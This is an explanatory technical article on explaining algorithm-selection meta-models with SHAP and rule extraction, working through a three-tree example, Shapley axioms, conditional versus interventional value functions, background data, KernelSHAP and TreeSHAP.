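# Explaining the recommendations of black-box meta-models with SHAP and extracted decision rules: what the explanations show and what they do not

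## What is a meta-model, and what would explain its recommendation?

A meta-model is a trained model that recommends an algorithm, a setting or a whole processing pipeline for a new dataset, using only a list of numbers that describe the dataset. People build meta-models because no algorithm is best for every dataset and trying every candidate on each new one takes too long. Many meta-models consist of hundreds of decision trees, too many for anyone to follow by reading, so researchers apply explanation methods to the trained model. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a single prediction among the input features. Rule extraction turns the whole model into readable rules or a graph of threshold tests.

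The underlying task is algorithm selection, which John Rice formalized in 1976. *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-learning-Based Algorithm Selection* (Zhu and Ler, 2026) restates Rice's scheme in four parts: a space of problems (here, datasets), a space of features that describe them, a set of algorithms to choose from, and a measure of performance. The goal is a mapping from features to algorithms that maximizes expected performance. Because the mapping uses only the features, two datasets with the same description get the same recommendation, however much they differ in other ways.

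### Clustering, where nobody has the answer key

Clustering sorts the rows of a table into groups of similar rows, without examples of the right grouping to learn from. The k-means algorithm treats each row as a point in space and divides the points into a preset number of groups, so that each point is as close as possible to the center of its group. DBSCAN grows clusters from regions where points are dense, so the clusters can take any shape, and it labels isolated points as noise.

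The choice of clustering algorithm can matter a lot. Xiao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CLUBench*, ran 24 clustering algorithms on 131 datasets whose true classes were known. On the ionosphere dataset, k-means with its best settings reached an accuracy of 70.7% and DBSCAN reached 92.3%. On dry_bean, k-means did better, with 87.9% against 56.9% for DBSCAN.

Those percentages can be calculated only because somebody had already labelled the points. A person with a new dataset has no labels, and often there is no single right grouping. A shop could reasonably group its customers by what they spend or by when they visit, and nothing in the data makes one choice correct. So people instead use scores they can compute from the data alone.

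The silhouette score is one of these. For a single point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette of the point is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the score of the whole clustering is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1. Near 1, points sit well inside their own cluster; around 0 they lie on a border; below 0 they are closer to some other cluster than to their own. The score favors tight, well-separated groups, which is also roughly what k-means aims for, so a perfectly sensible grouping into long curved bands can come out badly.

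The Hopkins statistic measures whether the data clump at all, before any clustering is done. It compares the distances from randomly chosen locations to their nearest data points with the distances from actual data points to their nearest neighbors. If the data clump, most random locations fall in empty space, so the first set of distances is much larger and the statistic is close to 1. If the data are uniformly distributed, it is about one half.

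### From past datasets to a recommendation

Camilo da Silva, Lorena and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AutoClustering*, a study that applies both SHAP and rule extraction to existing clustering recommenders, divide the work of such a system into two phases. In the offline phase the builders gather past datasets, compute a set of descriptive numbers (meta-features) for each, run the candidate algorithms and record how well each one did. The result is a table with one row per dataset, and they fit the meta-model to it. In the online phase a new dataset comes in, the software computes the same meta-features, and the meta-model returns a score for every option:

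*ŷ* = *f*(*x*, *π*),

where *x* is the list of meta-features and *π* a candidate pipeline. The recommendation is the candidate with the highest *ŷ*. (Some systems fit no such function. They look up the past datasets whose meta-features lie nearest and reuse whatever worked there.)

Recording how well each algorithm did requires some standard for a good result. Many builders use past datasets that have labels, and measure agreement with those labels by an index such as the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. A meta-model built this way predicts which algorithm will reproduce somebody's labels, which may not be the grouping a new user wants. Builders without labels have to use internal scores such as the silhouette, and the score's bias toward certain kinds of clusters then passes into the meta-model.

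Meta-features come in several families. Some are simple counts and averages, such as the number of columns; others are statistics like skewness and correlation, or measures of information such as entropy. Complexity measures estimate how much the groups overlap, and model-based ones record properties of a model fitted to the data. Landmarkers, the family that matters most for what follows, record how well a quick, simple algorithm performs on the dataset. A typical landmarker is the silhouette score of a fast k-means run, where a low value suggests that the data do not fall into the compact groups that k-means is designed to find. *ClustRecNet* (2025), which presents another clustering recommender, points out that there is no agreed best selection of meta-features.

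Xiao and colleagues also built meta-models from their benchmark to predict the performance of 273 combinations of algorithm and settings. They described each dataset by 249 meta-features, of which 119 are statistical and 130 are landmarkers (13 measurements of a k-means run, repeated for ten numbers of clusters). In five-fold cross-validation (fitting on four fifths of the datasets, testing on the rest, and rotating), the combinations chosen by the best meta-model had an average accuracy of 59.67%. Always using the k-means setting with the best past average gave 58.57%, and two of the three meta-models did slightly worse than this baseline. Picking the best combination for each dataset in hindsight would have given 74.65%.

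So the model gained about one point, out of a possible sixteen, over always making the same choice. The recommendations we want to explain may therefore not be very good. The table also had nearly twice as many meta-features as rows, and 131 rows is not few for this field. Zhu and Ler cite work on regression algorithms that had 39 real datasets to learn from, and an older estimate that much of what people knew about algorithm selection rested on around 100. With so few rows, some meta-features will correlate with an algorithm's success by chance.

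The same arrangement is used outside clustering. A router chooses which of several language models should answer a query, and *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) uses the word "meta-models" for routers that estimate how well a language model will do. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) describes a router whose input numbers characterize a single query instead of a dataset. One model answers 16 readable questions about the query, such as whether it calls for reasoning about code and how exact the answer must be, and outputs the probabilities of the answers as 40 numbers. A second model uses these numbers to predict a score for each of 20 language models, and the query goes to the one with the highest score. Over 11,481 benchmark queries, the router averaged 72.64%, against 69.23% for the best single language model.

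Anyone can read those 40 inputs, but Perifanis and colleagues add that displaying them is not a causal explanation of what the trees do with them.

### Trees, ensembles and black boxes

A decision tree is a branching series of threshold tests, such as whether a dataset's Hopkins statistic is above 0.8 and, if so, whether its silhouette score is at most 0. Each dataset follows one path to a leaf, which holds the output. A person can read a small tree in a minute.

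Small single trees tend to predict poorly, so engineers combine many into a tree ensemble. A random forest grows each tree from a different random sample of the training rows, then averages the trees' outputs or counts their votes. Boosting methods such as XGBoost and LightGBM grow the trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and add up their outputs. The three meta-models of Xiao and colleagues were a random forest, an XGBoost model and a LightGBM model.

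*Decision Predicate Graphs* (Arrighi, Pennella and colleagues, 2024) describes the product of such training as an opaque box, or black box. The term can mislead a little here, because every threshold in a forest is stored in the file and can be read. The forest is hard to understand because of its size. A forest of 500 trees with 30 leaves each contains 15,000 paths, and any one prediction combines 500 of them.

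One option is to use a model simple enough to read. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate method to the trained model without changing it. SHAP and rule extraction are both post-hoc, but they differ in scope. SHAP gives local explanations, which each concern one prediction (why DBSCAN for this dataset?), though people often average them over many datasets to rank features overall. Rule extraction aims for a global explanation, which describes the model's behavior across all inputs.

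### An example with three trees

Consider a meta-model that chooses between DBSCAN and k-means using three trees, each of which casts one vote. The example is adapted, with much simplification, from an illustration by Camilo da Silva and colleagues. Three trees are enough to show most of what can go right or wrong with SHAP or extracted rules, and few enough that readers can check every claim by hand.

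- Trees 1 and 2 are identical. If Hopkins is above 0.8 and the silhouette is at most 0, they vote for DBSCAN; otherwise for k-means. They test Hopkins first.
- Tree 3 votes for DBSCAN if the silhouette is at most 0 and the dataset has at most 10 columns; otherwise for k-means. It tests the silhouette first.

"Silhouette" here refers to the landmarker, which is the silhouette score of a quick k-means run. The meta-model's own score is the share of votes for DBSCAN, so it recommends DBSCAN when that share exceeds one half. The order of the tests doesn't change any vote, but it does change which tests are applied to a dataset before it reaches its leaf, because a dataset that fails the first test never reaches the second.

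With three yes-or-no tests there are eight possible combinations:

| Hopkins above 0.8 | Silhouette at most 0 | At most 10 columns | Votes for DBSCAN | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | trees 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | DBSCAN |
| yes | yes | no | trees 1 and 2 | 2/3 | DBSCAN |
| no | yes | yes | tree 3 | 1/3 | k-means |
| no | yes | no | none | 0 | k-means |
| yes or no | no | yes or no | none | 0 | k-means |

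The last row stands for four combinations. The example assumes that all eight combinations are equally common in the collection of past datasets, so the result of one test doesn't help predict the other two. Real meta-features rarely meet this assumption, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

The case to explain is a dataset with a high Hopkins statistic, a low silhouette and few columns (for example, 0.92, −0.08 and 5). All three trees vote for DBSCAN, and the score is 1.

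### Three things "why" could mean

If the owner of that dataset asks why the system recommended DBSCAN, they might want to know at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

The owner might want to know what the model computed. For the three trees, the table shows that Hopkins and the silhouette together produced two votes, and the silhouette and the column count together produced the third. The trees fully determine the answer, and checking it requires no knowledge of clustering. The answer can be exactly right even if the model gives terrible advice.

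The question might instead be about the collection of past datasets, such as whether DBSCAN tended to beat k-means on those with a low silhouette. Answering it means going back to the collection and counting. The model is only indirect evidence, since it may have missed a real pattern or picked up a chance one. It is easy to mistake a finding about the model for one about the collection. *AIM* (2026), a paper on debate among several multimodal language models, uses SHAP to rank the features of a router built from tree models. For each of three kinds of task, every numeric feature (71 to 82 of them, depending on the task) has a non-negligible average SHAP value in at least one of the router's two models, and *AIM* concludes that every feature carries useful signal. But SHAP values measure how much each feature moves the output, and a model can put weight on a column of pure noise. To show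 that a feature is useful, one would compare the router's performance with and without it.

Finally, the owner might want to know what makes DBSCAN succeed on data like these. The trees and the table of past results alone can't answer this, because it is a question about the algorithm and the data. Perhaps DBSCAN happened to do well on the narrow datasets in the collection, in which case tree 3's use of the column count reflects a real pattern there. But if the owner adds eight columns of zeros to the dataset, every distance between points stays the same, and so do the clusters that either algorithm finds. The dataset now has 13 columns, so tree 3 changes its vote and the score falls from 1 to 2/3. The column count was a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well on the training collection but is unrelated to what makes an algorithm succeed.

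A meta-model's prediction can differ from a pipeline's actual performance by much more than that. Camilo da Silva, in *From Pipeline Optimization To Problem-oriented Automl*, trained a meta-model on synthetic datasets, mostly with convex and moderately overlapping clusters, and then tested it on 3-Spiral, a benchmark of intertwined spirals. The meta-model predicts the adjusted Rand index of a candidate pipeline's clustering from meta-features and from the clustering's internal scores, including the silhouette. It predicted 0.975 for a k-means pipeline whose actual index was about 0, no better than random grouping. It predicted only 0.478 for another pipeline, which used a technique for capturing curved structure and reached 0.663.

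The silhouette score is also misleading, since it is higher for the useless grouping (0.354) than for the far better one (0.023). Tracing the 0.975 through every tree, feature by feature and without error, would not help the owner of the spiral data decide which algorithm to use.

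## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the features, and which choices change the numbers?

The three-tree meta-model gives the example dataset a score of 1, while its average score over the collection of past datasets is 0.25. SHAP divides the difference of 0.75 among the Hopkins statistic, the silhouette and the column count. Each share can be positive or negative, and the shares add up to 0.75.

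SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an early use of the rule on individual predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

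### Learning the features one at a time

Suppose we know nothing about the dataset at first and then learn its features one by one. Before we learn anything, the natural guess for its score is the average, 0.25. Then we learn that the silhouette is at most 0. Four of the eight combinations share this result, and their average score is 0.5, so the guess rises to 0.5. Repeating this for every set of features gives eight numbers, which are easiest to compare in twelfths:

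| Features we know | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 3/12 |
| Hopkins | 5/12 |
| silhouette | 6/12 |
| columns | 4/12 |
| Hopkins, silhouette | 10/12 |
| Hopkins, columns | 6/12 |
| silhouette, columns | 8/12 |
| all three | 12/12 |

The rule that assigns a number to each set of known features is the value function, *v*.

How much a feature adds depends on what we already know. The silhouette adds 3/12 if we learn it first and 6/12 if we learn it last, because neither of the other features can produce a vote for DBSCAN without a low silhouette. Nothing about the model makes one order the right one, so Shapley's rule averages over all six:

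| Order | Hopkins adds | Silhouette adds | Columns add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins, silhouette, columns | 2/12 | 5/12 | 2/12 |
| Hopkins, columns, silhouette | 2/12 | 6/12 | 1/12 |
| silhouette, Hopkins, columns | 4/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 |
| silhouette, columns, Hopkins | 4/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 |
| columns, Hopkins, silhouette | 2/12 | 6/12 | 1/12 |
| columns, silhouette, Hopkins | 4/12 | 4/12 | 1/12 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.375** | **0.125** |

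The three averages add up to 0.75, as they must, since every row does.

With many features it is quicker to group the orders. For a set *N* of *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* of features that leave out *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. The silhouette therefore gets (1/3)(3/12) + (1/6)(5/12) + (1/6)(4/12) + (1/3)(6/12) = 0.375, as before.

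### Why this division and no other

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get equal shares.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If one value function is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs, and the same goes for averages.

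Linearity lets us explain each tree in an ensemble separately. Trees 1 and 2 each give 0.375 to Hopkins and 0.375 to the silhouette. Tree 3 gives 0.375 to the silhouette and 0.375 to the column count. Averaging over the three trees recovers the ensemble's values of 0.25 for Hopkins, 0.375 for the silhouette and 0.125 for the column count.

The example also shows why the division is unique. Any value function is a sum of bonuses, each added only when every feature in a particular set is known. Here the bonuses, in twelfths, are 2 for Hopkins, 3 for the silhouette, 1 for the columns, an extra 2 for Hopkins and the silhouette together, and an extra 1 for the silhouette and the columns together. Under the dummy axiom, features outside a bonus's set get none of it. Symmetry and efficiency require the features in the set to split it equally, and linearity lets us add up the shares. The only share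 these axioms allow for the silhouette is therefore 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 twelfths.

The breakdown also shows that one of the 3 twelfths assigned to Hopkins is its half of a joint effect with the silhouette. The SHAP value of 0.25 doesn't show this, because it would be the same if Hopkins had an effect of 0.25 by itself and no joint effect.

Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list of conditions that leads to the same formula. They required that the shares add up to the prediction, that absent features get nothing, and that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, the feature's share does not fall.

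But all these theorems assume that someone has already chosen a value function, *v*. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) stress that each choice of *v* produces its own set of Shapley values. They also give models in which the usual choice assigns zero to the feature that decides the output, which a later section discusses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, go further and call the uniqueness result meaningless because researchers use so many versions of Shapley values. That seems too strong to me as a judgment of the theorem, but it is a fair warning against citing the axioms as proof that a particular set of numbers is right.

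### Explaining the score, the recommendation or a contrast

One choice is which output to explain. So far it was the score, the share of votes for DBSCAN. The owner of the dataset may care only about the recommendation, which we can write as 1 for DBSCAN and 0 for k-means. The model recommends DBSCAN exactly when Hopkins is above 0.8 and the silhouette is at most 0, so the column count never matters. The average over the eight combinations is again 0.25, and the shares come out differently:

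| | Hopkins | Silhouette | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Share of the recommendation | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

Both rows are correct. The column count moves the score from 2/3 to 1, and the recommendation is DBSCAN either way.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines that question for models whose output can be expressed as log-odds, a probability or an accept-or-reject decision. Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees on the log-odds scale, so a SHAP value of 0.4 from such a model is typically 0.4 units of log-odds and can't be converted to percentage points on its own.

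Many meta-models predict a separate performance figure for each candidate. The owner's question is then often why the system preferred one candidate to another, and the thing to explain is the difference between two predictions. Linearity makes this easy, because the shares of the difference are the differences of the shares. Take an invented meta-model that predicts the adjusted Rand index of each algorithm from two meta-features, the overlap between groups and the silhouette:

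| | Baseline | Overlap | Silhouette | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| k-means | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Low overlap makes the dataset easy for both algorithms and contributes nothing to the choice between them, but someone who explains only the winner's prediction will report it as the main reason for choosing DBSCAN. Subtracting one algorithm's row of SHAP values from the other's is valid only if both rows use the same value function and background data. If the model also takes a description of the candidate pipeline as input, the analyst has to hold that description fixed within each row, or SHAP will assign part of the prediction to the pipeline.

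For the three trees the contrast adds nothing new. The k-means score is 1 minus the DBSCAN score, so every share simply doubles.

### Two ways of not knowing a feature

A trained model needs a value for every input, so to compute *v* for a set of known features, we have to fill in the others. There are two main ways to do this.

The conditional version, sometimes called observational, averages the model's output over cases that agree with the known features, so it treats a known feature as evidence about the unknown ones. The interventional version, also called marginal, fixes the known features and takes the rest from background data, a sample of past datasets, even if the combination makes no sense. The two versions agree when the features are independent, so we did not have to choose between them in the three-tree example.

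The smallest case in which they give different results comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). A model takes two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, but ignores *x₂* and outputs the value of *x₁*. In the data, *x₁* is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and *x₂* is always a copy of it. We want to explain the output when both are 1. That output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

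Under the interventional version, learning *x₂* doesn't change the expected output, because we still draw *x₁* from the background and get 0.5 on average. *x₁* therefore gets all the credit. Under the conditional version, once we learn that *x₂* is 1, we know that *x₁* is 1 as well, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever input we learn first gets the whole 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.25 each.

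| | *x₁* | *x₂* |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

So the conditional version credits *x₂*, an input the model never uses. The dummy axiom still holds in a sense, because *x₂* changes the conditional value function. But most people who hear that unused features get zero will assume "unused" means unused by the model.

### The dispute over which is right

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. These are hard to estimate, so they simplified the computation by assuming that the features were independent, which turns the formula into the interventional one. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

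Janzing and colleagues objected that this improved the wrong thing. They argue that the interventional version is the right one to want because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real quantities. To find out what one input does, one sets it to a value and lets the others vary as they usually do, without shifting to match. This argument concerns only the program's computation, so it doesn't justify treating a SHAP value as an effect in the world. Causal versions, such as *do*-Shapley values, need further assumptions, which a later section discusses.

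Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The fitted model used only three features, but the conditional attributions were nonzero for the other seven too. They also found that when features are continuous, every feature can get the same share, whatever the model does. If no other row in the data shares any of a case's exact values, knowing any one of them identifies the case. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders makes the shares equal. In the three-tree example, if we condition on exact values such as 0.92 and −0.08 and no past dataset matches any of them, all three shares become 0.25.

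Nearby values can be counted as matching, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be. Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions with windows of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. They preferred to replace the unknown features with the values of a single reference case. This method has its own uniqueness theorem, but someone still has to choose the reference case.

The interventional version has a different drawback, which is that it mixes the values of two cases and can produce impossible inputs. In the coin example, it uses the model's output at *x₁* = 1, *x₂* = 0, which never occurs. This does no harm there because the model ignores *x₂*. A real tree ensemble will also return a number for an impossible input, but nothing in its training made that number sensible. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminate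 on real cases but behave harmlessly on the artificial mixtures, so that the explanation looks harmless too.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose, and they tested each version on a task that suits it. To test the interventional version, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced the features in that order with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. To test the conditional version, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using gene activity data from leukemia patients. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because the fitted model used only one gene from each correlated group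 and some of the genes it left out were real causes.

The loan result is not very surprising, because replacing features with their averages and watching the output is close to the definition of the interventional version for a linear model. The gene result is more informative, but Chen and colleagues also found that they could keep the interventional version and switch to a type of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Both tests used linear models, so we can't infer from them how large the differences would be with trees.

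They also give a good reason to compute conditional values deliberately. They trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, but the index still received conditional credit because it correlates with the other inputs. This can help someone check whether a model has found a substitute for a feature it was forbidden to use.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the disagreement precise by distinguishing ways a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the output. It is statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome, which can mean either none by itself or none beyond what the other features provide. Suppose the outcome in the coin example is the coin toss. Then *x₂* is functionally irrelevant, informative by itself, and uninformative once we know *x₁*. Whether *x₂* "matters" therefore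 depends on which definition of irrelevance we use.

The interventional version is the better choice for explaining what a meta-model computed, and Sarpong and Commey also recommend it as the default for tabular data. Conditional values are relevant to questions about the past datasets, but with a hundred or so rows, studying the datasets directly is probably more reliable.

### Why meta-features make the problem worse

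Meta-features are all computed from the same table, and many are near-duplicates by design, whereas the columns of an ordinary dataset are often separate measurements, such as a person's age and income. More than half of the 249 meta-features in the benchmark of Xiao and colleagues are the same few k-means measurements, repeated for different numbers of clusters. A dataset with a low silhouette score at four clusters will usually have a low one at five.

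Suppose a forest happens to split often on the silhouette at four clusters and rarely on the silhouette at five. Interventional SHAP gives most of the credit to the four-cluster silhouette, while conditional SHAP divides it between the two. If we retrain the forest with a different random seed, it may use the five-cluster silhouette instead, and the interventional credit will move to that feature. Each explanation would be accurate for its own forest, but the difference between them would come from the seed, so the first explanation would not show that the number four is special.

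Mixtures are also more often impossible. If a description includes the number of rows, the number of columns and their ratio, changing any one of them alone produces a dataset that cannot exist. Mixing ten silhouettes from two datasets gives a profile that k-means would rarely, if ever, produce. However, most meta-features are continuous numbers unique to one dataset, which makes exact conditional values equal for all features. Widening the window until some of 131 datasets match on dozens of meta-features would mean treating very different datasets as similar. I don't think there is a fully satisfactory solution other than reducing or grouping the meta-features before computing anything.

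### Background data

The background data determine what the prediction is compared with. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show how much this can matter with a linear model that takes height, weight and gender. They used a single reference case in which every input is 0. A man's gender received an attribution of 0 when 0 stood for male, but −10 when they recoded the model so that 1 stood for male, even though the predictions were identical.

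Averaging over a sample of real cases avoids such accidents, but the sample still matters. Go back to the three trees and change only the background. Instead of all eight combinations, use just the four with a low silhouette, as a laboratory might if it only ever works with data that k-means handles badly. The average score in this background is 0.5:

| Background | Baseline | Hopkins | Silhouette | Columns | Score |
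|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1 |
| The four with a low silhouette | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.167 | 1 |

The silhouette's share drops from the largest to zero, even though the trees and the dataset are the same. All three votes for DBSCAN still require a low silhouette, but every dataset in the comparison has one, so it can't explain how this dataset differs from them. Both backgrounds are valid, but they compare the dataset with different groups, and a chart that shows only the attributions doesn't show which group was used.

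### KernelSHAP: estimating the values for any model

With three features there are eight sets to evaluate, and with 249 there are about 9 × 10⁷⁴. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) explains that exact calculation is generally feasible only when the model has some structure to exploit, as trees and linear models do. For other models, one has to estimate the values by sampling.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, needs nothing but the ability to run the model. In its usual interventional form it works like this:

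1. Choose a set of features to treat as known, say Hopkins and the column count.
2. Take each dataset in the background, overwrite those two values with the ones from the dataset under explanation, and run the model. The average output is *v* for that set.
3. Repeat for many sets.
4. Fit a formula that predicts *v* by adding up one number for each known feature, starting from the baseline. The fitted numbers are the attributions.

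The fit does not treat all sets alike. A set of *k* features out of *n* gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) · *k* · (*n* − *k*) ],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set with one member weighs 70 times as much as a set with five. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, so in practice the software requires the formula to match those two exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every possible set included, the fitted numbers are the Shapley values.

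We can check this on the three trees. With three features, all six intermediate sets have the same weight, 1/3, and the best fit is again 0.25, 0.375 and 0.125. For the silhouette alone, however, the formula predicts 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625, while the true average is 0.5. Even when every SHAP value is exact, a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce a model in which features interact.

One explanation runs the model once for each pairing of a sampled set with a background dataset, so 2,000 sets and 100 background datasets take 200,000 runs. The result also contains sampling error, so another random seed gives somewhat different numbers and may change the order of features with similar values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that, for this family of methods, the error disappears as the number of sampled sets approaches the total, but with 249 features that total is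 too large to approach in practice.

Recent work mostly concerns which sets of features to sample. In paired sampling, a popular method, the program evaluates each set it draws and also the set of all remaining features. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains why this helps by proving that it gives the same estimates as fitting a richer formula with an extra term for every pair of features. *Adalina* (2026) derives a condition for when paired sampling helps. Better sampling brings the estimate closer to the Shapley value for the chosen value function and background, but it doesn't help in choosing them.

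### TreeSHAP: exact values for trees

Most meta-models in this field are tree ensembles, for which there are much faster methods. TreeSHAP has two forms, which use different value functions.

The path-dependent form needs no background data because each node of a trained tree stores how many training rows reached it. The algorithm follows the dataset's own branch at a test on a known feature, but at a test on an unknown feature it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Because a set of features affects a leaf only through the tests on the path to it, the algorithm can account for all sets in one pass through the tree. The running time for one prediction grows with *T* × *L* × *D*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* their depth. A forest of 500 trees with 30 leaves and a depth of 8 needs on the order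 of a million steps.

This method is usually described as exact, which is correct but easy to misread. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) points out that path-dependent SHAP can give different explanations for equivalent trees. We can see how with Tree 1 of the example if we drop the assumption that the tests are independent and suppose that the tree learned from ten datasets. Four pass both tests (high Hopkins and low silhouette), four fail both, one passes only the Hopkins test and one passes only the silhouette test.

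Tree 1 tests Hopkins first. Five of the ten datasets pass, and four of those five go on to pass the silhouette test. For our dataset, which passes both, the value function is 5/10 × 4/5 = 0.4 when we know nothing, 0.8 when we know Hopkins, 0.5 when we know the silhouette, and 1 when we know both. Hopkins adds 0.4 or 0.5 depending on the order, so it gets 0.45, and the silhouette gets 0.15. Now rebuild the tree with the silhouette test first. It casts the same vote for every dataset, but the numbers swap:

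| | Hopkins | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, Hopkins tested first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, silhouette tested first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either order | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, either order | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In this example, the path-dependent form matches neither version, although people sometimes describe it as an estimate of the conditional one. The difference comes entirely from the order of two tests. Only the interventional form of TreeSHAP explains the equivalent models alike here, although Sarpong and Commey's survey lists TreeSHAP among the methods that always do so.

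The interventional form of TreeSHAP compares the dataset being explained with one background dataset at a time. For each leaf, it finds which features a mixture of the two must take from each dataset to reach that leaf. A simple formula then gives each feature's share. For tree 1, if the background dataset passes both tests, there is no difference to explain, and both features get 0. If it fails only one test, the feature used in that test, silhouette or Hopkins, gets the full 1. If it fails both, each feature gets 1/2. Of the ten background datasets, four fail both tests and one fails only the silhouette test, so the silhouette's average share is (4 × 1/2 + 1)/10 = 0.3. Hopkins gets the same share, because one dataset fails only its test. If all four outcomes were equally common, each feature would get 0.375, as before.

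Explaining *n* datasets against *m* background datasets this way takes *n* × *m* comparisons. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes PLTreeShap, a method that processes the trees and the background in advance, after which the computation grows with *n* + *m*. Wettenstein and colleagues say the path-dependent form is still the most widely used because it is so efficient.

Wettenstein and colleagues' own contribution makes the calculation faster. Instead of listing orders, we can suppose that we learn each of the other features independently with probability *p*, and calculate how much the feature in question adds on average. The average of this amount over all *p* from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. For tree 1 with independent tests, Hopkins adds 0.25 if we don't know the silhouette and 0.5 if we do, so it adds 0.25 + 0.25*p* on average, and averaging over *p* gives 0.375. In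 general the amount is a polynomial in *p*. A standard numerical integration technique calculates a polynomial's average from its values at a few well-chosen points, and Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points are enough to reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic, even for very deep trees.

On 12 test models, their program was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and up to 58 times as fast for the effects of pairs of features. They have merged it into XGBoost. The popular shap package calls XGBoost's own code when a user asks for path-dependent values, so many people will use the new method without noticing. The new method computes the same path-dependent values as before, which still depend on the order of the tests.

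A meta-model trained on a hundred or so datasets is small enough that its builders can normally use the interventional form with every past dataset as background, so they have little reason to choose the path-dependent form for speed. Speed matters more for much larger ensembles. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed several algorithms on text-classification ensembles with up to 181,000 leaves and depths of up to 100. TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per prediction, and a variant called Linear TreeSHAP took between 7 and 87 milliseconds. Wettenstein and colleagues warn that Linear TreeSHAP is numerically unstable. A simple test for such errors is to check whether the attributions and the baseline still add up to the prediction.

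### From many explanations to one ranking

To rank features overall, researchers average each feature's absolute SHAP values across many datasets. They use absolute values because positive and negative values tend to cancel. In the three-tree example they cancel exactly, so all three features have a signed average of zero.

The averages of the absolute values over the eight combinations are 0.25 for the silhouette, 0.167 for Hopkins and 0.083 for the column count. They are a reasonable summary of how much each feature moves the score, but they don't show that a low silhouette favors DBSCAN. They also don't show that the effect of Hopkins depends on the silhouette. The absolute value for Hopkins is 0.25 on every dataset with a low silhouette and 0.083 on every other, and 0.167 is the midpoint of the two. A meta-feature that matters a lot for a few unusual datasets can have the same average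 as one that matters slightly for all of them.

The column count ranks third, with a third of the silhouette's value, but it never changes a recommendation. If we rank the features by their effect on the recommendation instead, Hopkins and the silhouette tie at 0.25 and the column count drops to zero. This ranking, or one based on the contrast between the leading candidates, is more useful for finding out which meta-features affect the choice of algorithm.

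Near-duplicates distort rankings too. If ten versions of a silhouette landmarker share a contribution of 0.30 equally, each has 0.03 and ranks below a single unrelated meta-feature with 0.05. To correct this, we can add up the signed values within each family of near-duplicates for every dataset, then take absolute values and average them across datasets. We can also treat the family as one feature, so that we learn all its members' values together. The two methods can give different results because they divide joint effects differently.

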